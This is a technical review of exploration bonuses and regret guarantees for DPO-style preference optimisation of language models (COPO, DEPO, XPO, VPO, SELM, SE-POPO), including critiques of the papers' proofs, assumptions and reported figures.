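COPO has the highest final score in each setting, but better exploration can't explain its lead after the first round, because by then every method has trained only on the dataset and on answers from the same starting model. After that, COPO's lead over DPO shrinks with the full dataset, from 5.9 to 4.7 points for Zephyr and from 2.8 to 2.4 for Llama. With a fifth of the data, it grows from 1.7 to 3.6 points, as we would expect if exploration helped.

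Some of COPO's early lead may come from its training with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, while the DPO and SELM models had all their weights adjusted. With α reduced from 0.1 to 0.01, COPO still led DPO by 2.0 points after Llama's first round, but by only 0.6 after the third. Bai and colleagues did not test α = 0, which would have separated the effect of the bonus from that of LoRA.

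### Exploration under a safety constraint

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, put the bonus inside the DPO loss. Their aim is to maximise the KL-penalised reward while keeping the average cost, a measure of harmfulness, at or below zero. The exploratory version of their method repeats these steps:

1. Train a model on reward comparisons, with bonuses in the DPO loss.
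2. Train a second model on comparisons of harmfulness, using the first model as the source of reward information.
3. Ask annotators whether the second model's answers are safe, and increase the weight on cost if it is too high.
4. Collect new pairs, each with one answer from the second model and one from a fixed baseline policy.

The bonus is an elliptical width with one-hot features for every possible prompt and answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the range of the rewards. When rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, an answer absent from the data receives a bonus of at least 4R_max, twice the largest possible reward gap. One-hot features treat every text as unrelated to the rest, so a label against one gibberish answer gives no information about any other.

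Theorem 5.1 states that the shortfall in reward and the excess cost both shrink with enough rounds and labels, however poorly the initial data cover the possible answers. But the bound contains the number of prompts times the number of answers, which is extremely large for text. Even a tiny problem requires many labels. With one prompt, three answers, 100 rounds, a regularisation constant of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 3.9 million new pairs per round.

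The theorem also assumes that both kinds of comparison follow the Bradley-Terry model, that some policy has an average cost strictly below zero, and that each fit finds the exact optimum within a prescribed set of policies. A further assumption concerns the baseline policy. For any policy π and some positive constant L,

E[ ( φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) )( φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) )ᵀ ] ⪰ L · E[ φ(x, y′) φ(x, y′)ᵀ ],

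with y from π and y′ from the baseline. The symbol ⪰ means that the left side is at least as large in every direction. With one-hot features, this is impossible. In the direction where all entries are equal, the left side is 0 and the right side is L. The theorem therefore does not apply to the setting in which Du and colleagues state it. The cause is the same as in the COPO proof, and measuring the widths of differences would be a natural repair.

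Another problem with the loss for costs is that, as printed, it conflicts with the prescribed set of policies. The loss lowers the probability of answers whose cost is uncertain, but the set includes the cost bonus with the opposite, optimistic sign. Du and colleagues tested only the method without exploration bonuses, so the experiments don't show which version works.

### Widths computed from hidden states

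Data-dependent exploration for preference optimization (DEPO), the method of Zhang, Tang and colleagues, measures the widths of differences and so avoids the problem with the constant. Its features are the last-layer hidden states of a frozen reference model, averaged over the answer's tokens and compressed to 512 numbers by a fixed random projection. The bonus is the average of

σ( r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′) + b(x, y, y′) )

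over answers y from the policy and y′ from a sampling policy, where r̂ is the implicit reward and b is proportional to the pair's width. Answers in uncertain pairs score higher, so the policy moves towards them.

To reduce sampling, the practical version uses stored answers. Its objective rewards a high value of σ( r̂(x, y′) + b ), so b can affect training only through the slope of σ, which is steepest at zero. At the start of training r̂ is zero, so more uncertainty makes training raise the probability of y′ less strongly. More uncertainty has the opposite effect only if y′ has lost enough probability.

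The effect is also small. Zhang, Tang and colleagues rescale the widths so that a typical b is about 0.02, regardless of how much data they have. For a pair ten times as uncertain as that (b ≈ 0.2), the push is 1% weaker than with b = 0 if r̂ is 0, and 9% stronger if r̂ is −1.

After three rounds of training starting from a Llama-3-8B model, DEPO won 41.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, ahead of XPO with 38.2% and online DPO with 36.1%. The most relevant comparison is with POPO, an earlier method by Chen and colleagues whose bonus has the same form without b. POPO won 40.1%. On easy coding problems, DEPO solved 62.5% and POPO 58.2%, but on hard ones their scores differed by only half a point. It is difficult to see how such a small change to the bonus could produce the 4.3-point gap on easy problems.

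Zhang, Tang and colleagues also report that DEPO's comparisons cover more of the feature space than DPO's, with an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum against 73%. These figures are inconsistent with others in the same table. For DPO, ten directions account for 69% of the variation. Under the stated definition, that limits the effective dimension to about 21 out of 512, or 4%.

Their regret bound has a similar weakness. It replaces a worst-case term of order d√T with one of order √(dT/γ), where γ measures how evenly the comparisons cover the d features. But γ can't exceed 1/d when the feature differences have length at most 1, so the new term is never smaller than the old one, ignoring logarithmic factors.

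### Ensembles, cost and the choice of features

An earlier method estimates uncertainty from the reward model. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used an approximate posterior over reward models, meaning a range of models that are all plausible given the labels. An ensemble of reward models can approximate this range. A pair of answers is worth labelling only when the models rank them differently.

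Later work mostly estimates uncertainty from the language model's own hidden states. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) add elliptical widths directly to the reward in reinforcement learning, and DEPO takes its features from their paper. Uncertainty estimates also have other uses in DPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) varies the strength of the KL penalty by token, and *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) uses uncertainty about rewards pessimistically.

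Using hidden states adds little computation. DPO already runs the reference model on every answer, so DEPO gets its features with almost no extra work and needs only a 512 × 512 matrix, which it updates without a new inversion. COPO adds one small network. An ensemble requires several reward models, or at least several output layers on a shared one. The one-hot matrix of Du and colleagues would need a row for every possible text, so a practical version would have to use other features.

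The choice of features matters more than the amount of computation. If annotators care about accuracy but the features record only length and tone, a true and a false answer of the same length and tone have identical features. The width of their difference is then exactly zero, even if no annotator has ever compared them. Averaging over tokens makes a milder version of this problem likely. One wrong number in a 300-token solution directly changes one token's state, and averaging divides that change by 300, although the states of later tokens may also change.

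Features that annotators don't care about cause the opposite error, because the method uses labels on differences that are new but irrelevant. In COPO's last round on Zephyr, answers grew longer and the length-controlled win rate dropped slightly. Bai and colleagues suspect a similar error, in which COPO counted longer answers as novel.

The width cannot reveal either problem, because it depends only on which answers annotators compared, not on their labels. It shrinks at the same rate whether the linear model predicts the labels well or badly. Disagreement in an ensemble does depend on the labels, but models trained on the same features can still make the same wrong prediction.

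## What the regret guarantees prove

XPO, VPO and SELM each come with a theorem that the method finds a nearly optimal policy, even though their bonuses contain no explicit measure of uncertainty. All three proofs split a policy's shortfall into a part that the bonus controls and a part that the comparisons control. The bounds differ in how they depend on β and on the range of the rewards. All three theorems assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss and that the best policy is among the candidates.

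### The theorem for XPO

Xie and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that, with a suitable α and with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy π̂ from T rounds satisfies

J_max − J(π̂) ≲ (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ),

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The other symbols are:

- R_max is the top of the reward range, which starts at 0.
- V_max limits the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) in both directions, for every candidate policy and every answer. Xie and colleagues expect it to be no larger than about R_max when the policy's log-probabilities come from a linear score.
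- |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Only its logarithm matters, so a million candidates contribute 13.8 and a trillion contribute 27.6.
- C_cov is coverability, the largest ratio between any candidate's probability of an answer and that of the best single covering distribution.

For a single prompt, C_cov is the sum over all answers of the highest probability that any candidate policy gives that answer. If each of a thousand policies always gives one answer, and no two give the same one, C_cov is 1,000. It is at most 10 if all the policies divide their probability among the same ten answers.

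The bound shrinks as 1/√T. For a fixed β, a faster rate is possible, since the later results on KL-penalised learning described above give regret of order log T.

The penalty weight β doesn't appear in the bound, but it can affect it through C_cov. Every candidate stays within a factor of exp(V_max/β) of the reference policy, so C_cov is at most exp(V_max/β). At that limit, with V_max = 1, √C_cov is about 148 for β = 0.1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.05. XPO therefore avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β only if some distribution covers the candidates much better than the reference policy does.

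### Two ways to fall short

The proof starts from the exact formula that motivated XPO's bonus. With the reference policy as the comparison policy, it reads

J_max − J(π) = β · E_ref[ log π(y|x) − log π*(y|x) ] + ( E_π[ e(x, y) ] − E_ref[ e(x, y) ] ),

where π* is the best policy and e is the implicit reward of π minus the true reward. This follows from two facts. The quantity r − β log(π*/π_ref) has the same value for every answer to a prompt, so its average over the reference policy's answers is J_max. And J(π) equals −E_π[e], by the definition of e. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives the formula.

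The first term is the optimism part, and the bracket is the prediction-error part. Two policies from the earlier examples show how they differ.

| Policy | Optimism part | Prediction-error part | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy in the two-answer example, β = 0.05 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Policy that wrongly favours the rare answer C, β = 0.1 | −0.52 | 1.97 | 1.45 |

The reference policy makes no relative error on its own answers. It falls short only because it seldom gives the better answer, and comparing its own samples with each other may never reveal this. The policy that favours C is too optimistic, so its first term is negative. It falls short only because it overestimates C relative to familiar answers, and comparing C with those answers would correct this error.

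### From past errors to present ones

The prediction-error part in round t concerns answers from the current policy π_t, but the comparisons so far came from earlier policies. Let N_t(y) be the sum of the probabilities that earlier policies gave to answer y, which is the expected number of times they produced it. A good fit to the data keeps the squared error small on answers with a large N_t(y), so large errors can remain only on answers for which π_t(y) is high compared with N_t(y).

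This can't happen often. If every policy gives y the same probability, the ratio π_t(y)/N_t(y) is 1, ½, ⅓ and so on in successive rounds, and its sum over T rounds is only about log T. Coverability extends the argument to all answers. No candidate gives y a probability above C_cov · μ(y), where μ is the covering distribution, and the values of μ add up to 1. So the sum of π_t(y)²/N_t(y) over all answers and rounds is of order C_cov · log T. This leaves out an initial phase for each answer, when N_t(y) is tiny, but those phases together add only about C_cov.

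The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds the current errors in terms of the past ones. Leaving out logarithms and the factors that depend on the reward range, the result is

average prediction-error part ≲ (α/β) · C_cov + (β/α) · S,

where S is the average squared error of each round's policy on the kinds of pairs collected before that round. This inequality holds for any positive α. Xie and colleagues use the optimism weight here because the right-hand side then matches the training loss.

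After rescaling, XPO's loss is an estimate of the optimism part plus (β/α) times the squared error on past pairs. The best policy is one of the candidates, and both quantities are zero for it. The policy that minimises the loss can therefore do worse only because of random variation in the data, which adds about (β/α) · log|Π|/t in round t. Averaging over the rounds gives

average shortfall ≲ (α/β) · C_cov + (β/α) · log|Π| / T.

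The two terms are equal when α = β · √( log|Π| / (T · C_cov) ), and their sum is then 2√( C_cov · log|Π| / T ). The theorem's α has this form, divided by (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max). For example, with C_cov = 2, log|Π| = 10 and T = 1,000, the best choice is α = 0.07β and the sum is 0.28. Making α ten times larger or smaller raises the sum to 1.4. When α is too large, the labels have too little influence on the policy. When α is zero, as in online DPO, the second term is infinite and the argument gives no bound.

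### What the bound gives in the two-answer example

In the two-answer example, R_max is 1, V_max is 3/8 for small β, C_cov is about 2, and there are two candidates. If we set the unspecified constant to 1 and δ to 5%, the bound falls to 1/8 after about 100 million comparisons. β must be below about 0.0065 for Proposition 2.1, the earlier result on passive exploration, to imply that online DPO's shortfall stays above 1/8 for that long.

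XPO does much better here, since a single pair of Bs is enough to make it switch to the better policy. The theorem therefore establishes how the number of comparisons grows with the size of the problem, but it greatly overestimates the number itself, so a developer can't use it to work out how many labels a bonus would save at β = 0.1.

The guarantee also holds when XPO collects comparisons in large batches or adds existing preference data from the reference policy. A more general version replaces C_cov with the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which also gives polynomial bounds for decision problems with linear structure or a small number of states.

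### VPO's bound and its dependence on β

Cen, Mei and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in d known features. The features and the weights have lengths of at most 1 and C, so all rewards lie between −C and C. Their Theorem 1 states that, with high probability,

Regret(T) ≤ Õ( exp(2C + C/β) · √(κdT) ),

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and κ is the largest ratio π_cal/π_ref for any answer. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, κ is 1. If it makes some answer 100 times as likely, the bound is 10 times as large.

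The next table compares the leading factors for C = 1. For XPO, these rewards have a range of R_max = 2, and V_max is also 2.

| β | VPO: exp(2C + C/β) | XPO: (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 218 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 218 |
| 0.1 | 163,000 | 218 |
| 0.05 | 3.6 × 10⁹ | 218 |

VPO has the smaller factor when β is above about 0.3. At β = 0.1, even with κ = d = 1 and ignoring the logarithms, VPO's bound on the average regret per round takes 6.6 billion rounds to fall below 2, the full range of the rewards. At β = 1, it takes about 100. The table leaves out the other terms, which are √(κd) for VPO and √(C_cov · log|Π|) for XPO, and C_cov may grow as β shrinks.

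The proof again handles optimism and overestimation separately. Because the fit is biased toward reward functions with a high attainable value, it underestimates the true best value by at most 1/α times a difference in fit to the data. The overestimation of the current policy's reward is a sum of the elliptical widths described in the previous section. A standard lemma limits the sum of their squares to about 2d · log T, however the policies change, which gives the √(dT).

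### Whether sampling both answers from the current policy is to blame

In this proof, the 1/β in the exponent comes only from the sampling scheme. VPO centres its rewards on π_cal, so the proof must bound the error in the reward difference between an answer from the policy and an answer from π_cal. But in VPO's data, both answers in each pair come from an earlier policy π_s. To account for this mismatch, the proof multiplies the squared error by the largest ratio π_cal/π_s, which is at most κ · exp(2C/β). After the square root is taken, this factor becomes √κ · exp(C/β).

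The ratio is large when a policy has almost stopped giving familiar answers. In the example with C, the reference policy gives an acceptable answer 99% of the time and the mistaken policy 0.45% of the time, a ratio of about 220. If VPO drew the second answer from π_cal, this step would be unnecessary, and the same argument would give regret of order exp(2C) · √(dT). XPO has no such factor because one answer in each of its pairs comes from the policy it uses to evaluate the bonus.

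The failure case that Li and Yan constructed, described earlier, shows that VPO can need exponentially many rounds with at least some calibration policies, so this step is not just a loose part of the proof.

The theorem understates how the regret bound grows with d. The last step of the proof also contains a factor of log(|R|/δ), where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. A grid fine enough to represent d unknown weights needs exponentially many points in d, so log|R| is of order d, but the theorem treats the factor as an ordinary logarithm. With the theorem's α, the bound therefore grows as d^(3/2) rather than √d. A different α would reduce this to d.

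Cen, Mei and colleagues also measured regret directly in two simulated problems, one with ten possible answers and β = 1, the other with fifty and β = 5. Over 50 runs of each, a well-chosen α gave lower cumulative regret in the long run than fitting without a bonus, but slightly higher regret in the first 100 iterations. The exponential factor is small at these values of β, so the simulations don't test the setting where the bound becomes useless.

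### SELM's theorem

The first version of *Self-Exploring Language Models* had no sample-complexity result. Zhang and colleagues added one in the second version and credit the proof technique to XPO, stressing that it is not a new contribution of their own. Theorem 5.3 gives

Regret(T) ≲ √( d_PGEC · exp(2R_max) · T · log(|Π|/δ) ).

Here d_PGEC, the preference-based generalized eluder coefficient, takes the place of coverability. It measures how large the errors on new pairs can be when the errors on past pairs are small. For log-linear policies with d features, it is at most order d, up to logarithmic factors. The sample complexity is therefore again of order 1/ε².

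The proof for SELM closely follows XPO's, with the same split into an optimism part and a prediction-error part. It covers only the version of SELM that samples pairs as XPO does, not the version used in the experiments.

The bound looks similar to XPO's, but R_max has a different meaning. It limits log(π/π_ref) without the factor β, so in XPO's notation it equals V_max/β. With V_max = 1 and β = 0.1, R_max is 10 and contributes a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to the bound. The bound therefore depends exponentially on 1/β, while XPO's does not. The constants chosen in the proof give β · exp(2R_max) outside the square root instead of exp(R_max), which raises the factor to about 49 million for the same values.

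The exponential dependence on 1/β looks avoidable. The DPO loss applies the logistic function to β times the log-ratios, but the lemma showing that a low loss implies a small squared error omits this β. Including it would replace R_max in the exponent with βR_max = V_max, which removes the 1/β, as in XPO.

### Why near-certain comparisons are costly

XPO's factor e^(2R_max) and VPO's factor exp(2C) both come from the shape of the Bradley-Terry model. Labels give evidence about the probability that one answer beats another, and the method has to convert this into a difference in rewards. When the reward gap is z, a small change in the gap changes the win probability by σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) times that amount. This slope shrinks roughly as e^(−z), so once one answer wins almost every time, even a large change in its reward hardly affects the labels.

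| Reward gap | Win rate of the better answer | Slope | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 20 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

Xie and colleagues call the exponential dependence on R_max an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees have it. However, the loss of information depends on which answers the annotator compares. Suppose the reference policy's answers have a reward of 0, a good answer has 5 and an excellent one has 6. Against the reference, the good answer wins 99.33% of the time and the excellent one 99.75%. It takes about 4,100 labels to make this difference twice its standard error. Comparing the two answers directly takes only about 15 labels, because the excellent one wins 73% of the time.

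XPO always draws the second answer from the reference policy. This avoids VPO's problem at small β, but it produces more near-certain comparisons as the policy improves. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore criticises this sampling scheme.

### Replacing the opponent in stages

Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, keeps the second answer's source fixed for a while and then replaces it with something better. They call this source the sampler. The method works as follows:

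1. Use the reference policy as the first sampler.
2. For T rounds, draw one answer from the current policy and one from the sampler, ask which is better, and refit the policy with a bonus. This inner loop is called POPO.
3. Form an equal mixture of the T policies from step 2 and make it the new sampler.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been about R_max stages, and return the last mixture.

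The bonus in the inner loop is the policy's predicted win rate against the sampler. Training maximises the fit to the comparisons plus

α · E[ σ( r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′) ) ], with y from the policy and y′ from the sampler,

where r̂ is the implicit reward. This is optimism about winning comparisons instead of optimism about the reward itself. An answer that already wins 99% of its comparisons has little more to gain, however high its reward might be.

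For the inner loop, Chen and colleagues define regret as the difference between the best answer's win rate against the sampler and the current policy's win rate, summed over the rounds. Theorem 4.4 bounds it by a quantity of order

√( dT · log(T/d) · log(|R|/δ) ) + βT · C_KL,

where C_KL is the KL divergence between the policy with the highest reward and the reference policy. There is no exponential factor, because the proof never has to convert win rates into rewards. A rare best answer costs little: if the reference policy gives it once in 268,000 answers, C_KL is only 12.5.

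The α printed with this theorem appears to be inverted. It is proportional to 1/√T, and inserting it into the last step of the proof gives a bound of order T^(3/2), which is worse than no learning. An α proportional to √T, as in VPO, gives the stated result.

The remaining task is to turn a high win rate into a high reward. Lemma 4.1 does this whenever an answer y is at most one unit of reward better than the sampler's answer y′. In that case,

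r(x, y*) − r(x, y) ≤ 20 · R_max · ( P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ),

where y* is the best answer. The condition ensures that y beats y′ no more than 73% of the time. If y* is much better than y, the difference between their win rates is then at least about a quarter, and if y* is only slightly better, the slope of σ is still large enough to show it.

The condition may fail while the sampler is still poor, but then the policy has already improved on the sampler by more than one unit of reward. So, apart from a small probability of failure, each stage either brings the policy close to the best answer or gains at least one unit. After about R_max stages, further gains of this size are impossible, so the policy must be close to the best answer.

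### What the polynomial bound improves

Theorem 4.5 concludes that SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the highest reward using a number of comparisons of order

d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ) / ε²,

up to logarithms. The seventh power comes from adding up the possible failures. Each stage can fail with a probability of about R_max · √(d · log|R|/T), there are R_max stages, and a failure can cost up to R_max in reward. The total shortfall is therefore about R_max³ · √(d · log|R|/T). Keeping this below ε requires R_max⁶ · d · log|R|/ε² comparisons per stage, and multiplying by the number of stages gives the seventh power.

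In XPO's theorem, the bound on the shortfall contains a factor of e^(2R_max), so the number of comparisons in its guarantee contains a factor of e^(4R_max). The next table compares these factors with e^(R_max), roughly how fast the number of labels grows in the previous table.

| R_max | e^(R_max) | XPO's theorem: e^(4R_max) | SE-POPO's theorem: R_max⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 163,000 | 2,187 |
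| 5 | 148 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 78,125 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁷ |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 5.5 × 10³⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁹ |

SE-POPO's polynomial factor is far smaller than the factor in XPO's theorem. But if the number of labels XPO actually needs grows only as e^(R_max), SE-POPO's factor is larger than XPO's for reward ranges between about 1.2 and 21. At a range of 21, the odds of the better answer winning exceed a billion to one. Both theorems probably overestimate the labels needed, so comparing them doesn't show which method would need fewer at ordinary reward ranges.

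Chen and colleagues measure the reward without the KL penalty and let β shrink faster than 1/√T, whereas XPO's theorem holds for any fixed β. They also assume each win probability is a linear function of d known features. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a linear reward gives win probabilities that follow an S-shaped curve, so representing them linearly may require many more features than the reward itself. Part of the problem's difficulty may therefore appear as a larger d, although an appendix extends the result to a more general measure of complexity.

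### The simplified bonus and a test of the sampler

The full bonus requires fresh answers from the policy at every training step, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They therefore drop the policy's own answer from it and use

α · E[ σ( −r̂(x, y′) ) ], with y′ from the sampler.

They prove that this changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the regret bound keeps its form when β is small. Like XPO's term, the simplified bonus lowers the probability of familiar answers, but it can never exceed α, and its push weakens as the probability falls. At an implicit reward of −5, its push on an answer's log-probability is about 3% of its initial strength, whereas the push from XPO's logarithmic term stays constant.

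Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of sampler separately from the bonus. They trained a Llama-3-8B model with iterative DPO, drawing the second answer from either the current policy or the original model. After two rounds, the win rates against the original model were nearly equal, at 87.0% when the current policy supplied the second answer and 86.8% when the original model did. After three rounds, they were 91.2% and 89.4%.

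The average rewards show a larger difference, but two figures seem to be swapped. As printed, the third-round average is −2.63 with the current policy and −0.02 with the original model, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' conclusion. In their main results, they report an average of −0.02 for ordinary iterative DPO, which uses the current policy, and an almost identical win rate of 91.3%. If we swap the two figures, the current policy's advantage in average reward grows from 0.7 after the second round to 2.6 after the third. This fits the theory that an outdated opponent stops providing useful labels.

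The test doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues' warning against drawing both answers from the current policy, because that warning concerns small β, where the policy may stop giving familiar answers. SE-POPO's staged sampler is a compromise because the opponent improves but stays fixed long enough to provide a stable comparison.

Not all newer guarantees keep the polynomial dependence. The confidence bound for DEPO, published in 2026, again contains a factor that grows exponentially with the limit on the reward weights.

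## What the guarantees assume about language models

A language model gets the benefit of these theorems only if its training meets their conditions. In the proof for XPO, most of the conditions support a single inequality. In every round t, the policy that training returns must do at least as well on the combined loss as the best policy π*:

L(π_t) + α · Σ log π_t(ỹ|x) ≤ L(π*) + α · Σ log π*(ỹ|x).

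The proof assumes that π* is one of the candidate policies and that training finds the exact minimum. To show that a low loss implies accurate rewards, it also needs labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model and a limit on how far any candidate departs from the reference policy. Coverability then limits how often new policies can favour answers whose rewards are still wrong.

### The best policy is among the candidates

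For a language model, the candidate policies are all the possible weight settings of one network. Xie and colleagues assume that one of these settings gives the best policy, and they call this assumption minimal. It is stronger than it sounds, even for a large network, because the best policy must weight each possible next token by the best value still achievable after it. This takes more than recognising good answers, since that value depends on all possible continuations.

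For example, suppose the prompt is the product of two large primes and the reward is 1 for naming one of them. Checking an answer takes a single division, but the best policy must get the first digit right before writing anything else. A network that can represent this reward may therefore be unable to represent the best policy.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* proves that the problem also arises in a much simpler class, where the reward is a sum of terms linear in features of the text so far and the policy's next-token scores are linear in the same features. The best policy still generally lies outside the class.

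If no candidate is exactly right, a weaker guarantee survives. Let π̄ be the closest candidate, and let m be its mean squared error on the reward gaps in the collected pairs. Repeating the earlier calculation with π̄ in place of π*, and leaving out the same constants, gives

average shortfall ≲ 2√( C_cov · ( log|Π|/T + m ) ) + β · E_ref[ log π̄(y|x) − log π*(y|x) ].

More data no longer brings the first term to zero. With C_cov = 2 and a typical error of 0.1 in a reward gap (m = 0.01), the term levels off at 0.28, provided α stops shrinking at some point. The theorem's α falls as 1/√T, which magnifies the effect of m as T grows.

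The bound also grows with the number of candidate policies. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights has 2^(128 billion) possible settings, so log|Π| is about 9 × 10¹⁰. Taken literally, the theorem guarantees nothing until there are at least tens of billions of comparisons. This count surely overstates the difficulty, because many settings give almost the same policy, but nobody knows the right number.

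VPO's theorem assumes a stricter version of the condition, in which the true reward is linear in features that stay fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the features as well as the weights on them. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* points to some evidence that fine-tuned networks still behave almost as if their features were fixed.

### No answer's probability changes too much

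XPO's theorem requires |log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )| ≤ V_max/β for every candidate policy and every answer. The proof uses this limit to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the sampled bonus and to convert predicted win rates into reward gaps.

The limit applies to a whole answer, so the longer the answer, the less each token's probability can change on average. With V_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the log-ratio can be at most 10. Spread evenly over 300 tokens, this is 0.033 per token, so each token's probability can rise or fall by about 3%. One token whose probability drops from 50% to 0.001% is enough to exceed the limit, since the natural log of 50,000 is 10.8.

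The best policy always meets the condition with V_max = R_max, because its implicit reward is the true reward minus a constant that lies in the same range. Other candidate policies may need a larger V_max. The DPO model that Song and colleagues trained to summarise text had a KL divergence of 69 from its reference, so its log-ratio averaged 69 on its own answers. If β were 0.1, V_max would have to be at least 6.9.

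That alone would not make XPO's guarantee useless, because the guarantee depends only linearly on V_max. With R_max = 1, going from V_max = 1 to 6.9 multiplies the required comparisons by about 16 if coverability stays the same. SELM's bound is much more sensitive because it is exponential in the log-ratio itself, and e⁶⁹ is about 10³⁰.

Xie and colleagues describe V_max as measurable and controllable in practice. A developer can measure log-ratios on sampled answers, but not their maximum over all possible texts. Capping each token's log-ratio would guarantee a cap on the whole answer's, but in the example above no token's probability could then change by more than about 3%, which would prevent most learning.

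The limit matters more for XPO than for plain DPO, because without it the XPO loss may have no minimum. Suppose an answer from the reference policy loses its only comparison. Lowering its probability reduces the DPO loss towards zero and also reduces α · log π(ỹ|x), which has no lower limit. Training could therefore make the combined loss arbitrarily negative by driving that probability towards zero. In a real run, the small number of training steps prevents this, whereas the theorem relies on V_max to prevent it.

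### Coverability is small

For a single prompt, coverability (C_cov) is the sum, over all answers, of the highest probability that any candidate gives that answer. If each of N candidates always gives the same answer, and no two candidates share an answer, then each of those N answers contributes 1 to the sum and C_cov = N.

If the candidates can produce any text, N is the number of possible texts. For a vocabulary of size |A| and answers of H tokens, this gives the general bound C_cov ≤ |A|^H. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 300 tokens, the bound is about 10¹⁴¹⁰.

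The limit on log-ratios gives the much lower bound exp(V_max/β), or about 22,000 for V_max = 1 and β = 0.1. Xie and colleagues expect the true value to be far below this when the reference policy covers the candidates badly. Whether it is depends on how flexible the candidates are. Suppose the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over K answers, with K well above exp(V_max/β), and every policy within the limit is a candidate. For each answer, some candidate then raises its probability to exp(V_max/β)/K. Adding this up over K answers gives

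C_cov = K · exp(V_max/β) / K = exp(V_max/β).

In this case, XPO's guarantee contains the exponential dependence on 1/β that it was meant to avoid.

Coverability (C_cov) is small only when a policy can't raise the probability of one answer without also raising the probabilities of many similar ones. If training could only change the mixture of ten fixed writing styles, C_cov would be at most 10, however many texts each style contains. Real fine-tuning lies somewhere between this case and one where each answer's probability can change independently. Networks generalise, so training on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers, but they can also memorise particular texts.

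There seems to be no published estimate of coverability for a language model. An exact value would require finding, for every possible text, the weights that make it most likely. A lower bound would be easier to get. One could fine-tune the model separately on each of N different answers to a prompt, within the limit on log-ratios, and add up the probability of each answer under the model tuned on it.

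For linear models, the guarantee can use the number of features d instead of coverability. Xie and colleagues show that the shortfall is then at most of order R_max · e^(2R_max) · √(d²/T). With 4,096 features, R_max = 1 and the unspecified constants set to 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 still requires about 90 billion comparisons.

### The labels follow a fixed reward

Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the true reward explains the labels best on average. Without this assumption, the policy that fits the comparisons best may depend on which pairs the method collected.

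Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the data contain only the first two kinds of pair, the fitted reward is 0.85 higher for A than for B and 0.85 higher for B than for C. The fit therefore predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. Because XPO always takes the second answer from the reference policy, that policy can determine the result. The comparisons favour A if the reference policy nearly always gives B, and they favour B if it nearly always gives C.

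Majority preferences can be circular even when every annotator is consistent. If a third of them rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Cen, Mei and colleagues cite identity preference optimization, an alternative to DPO whose designers object to turning pairwise preferences into rewards at all. Xie and colleagues leave more general preference models for later work.

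A reward model used as the labeller gives every answer a fixed score, so its preferences can't be circular. But if the higher-scoring answer always wins, as in SELM's ranking, an answer that is better by 0.01 wins as reliably as one that is better by 5, and the fitted gap keeps growing until training stops. A developer can avoid this by drawing each label at random, so that an answer wins with probability σ(its score minus the other answer's score), which makes the Bradley-Terry model hold exactly.

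In their language-model experiment, Xie and colleagues get the labels from a pairwise preference model. Such a model takes both answers as input together, so it need not give either one a fixed reward.

Some biases do little harm. If a judge adds 0.5 to the reward of whichever answer comes first, and the order is random, a true gap of 1 produces a win rate of 72% instead of 73%, and the fitted gap is 0.94. A bias towards long answers doesn't average out in this way. The labels still satisfy the assumption that they follow a fixed reward, but it isn't the reward the developer wanted.

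### Training finds the exact minimum

The proof still holds with a small training error. If the combined loss ends up η above its minimum, η is added to log|Π| in the bound. With log|Π| = 10 and 1,000 comparisons, an η of 10 would loosen the bound only slightly. That η averages 0.01 per pair, compared with a DPO loss of 0.69 per pair at the start of training. But nobody can check whether η is this small for a real network, because the value of the minimum is unknown.

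The bonus can also create several local minima, and Xie and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as β shrinks. As β approaches zero, for a suitable α, the loss for a log-linear policy approaches the standard form of optimism over whole reward functions, which is intractable in general.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* confirms that the difficulty is real, at least in the worst case. Its Theorem 4.1 covers any method that explores by sampling from linear softmax policies, which multiply the reference probability by exp( θᵀφ(x, y) / β ) and rescale. This includes XPO, VPO, SELM and any other method that changes the DPO loss, when they use such policies.

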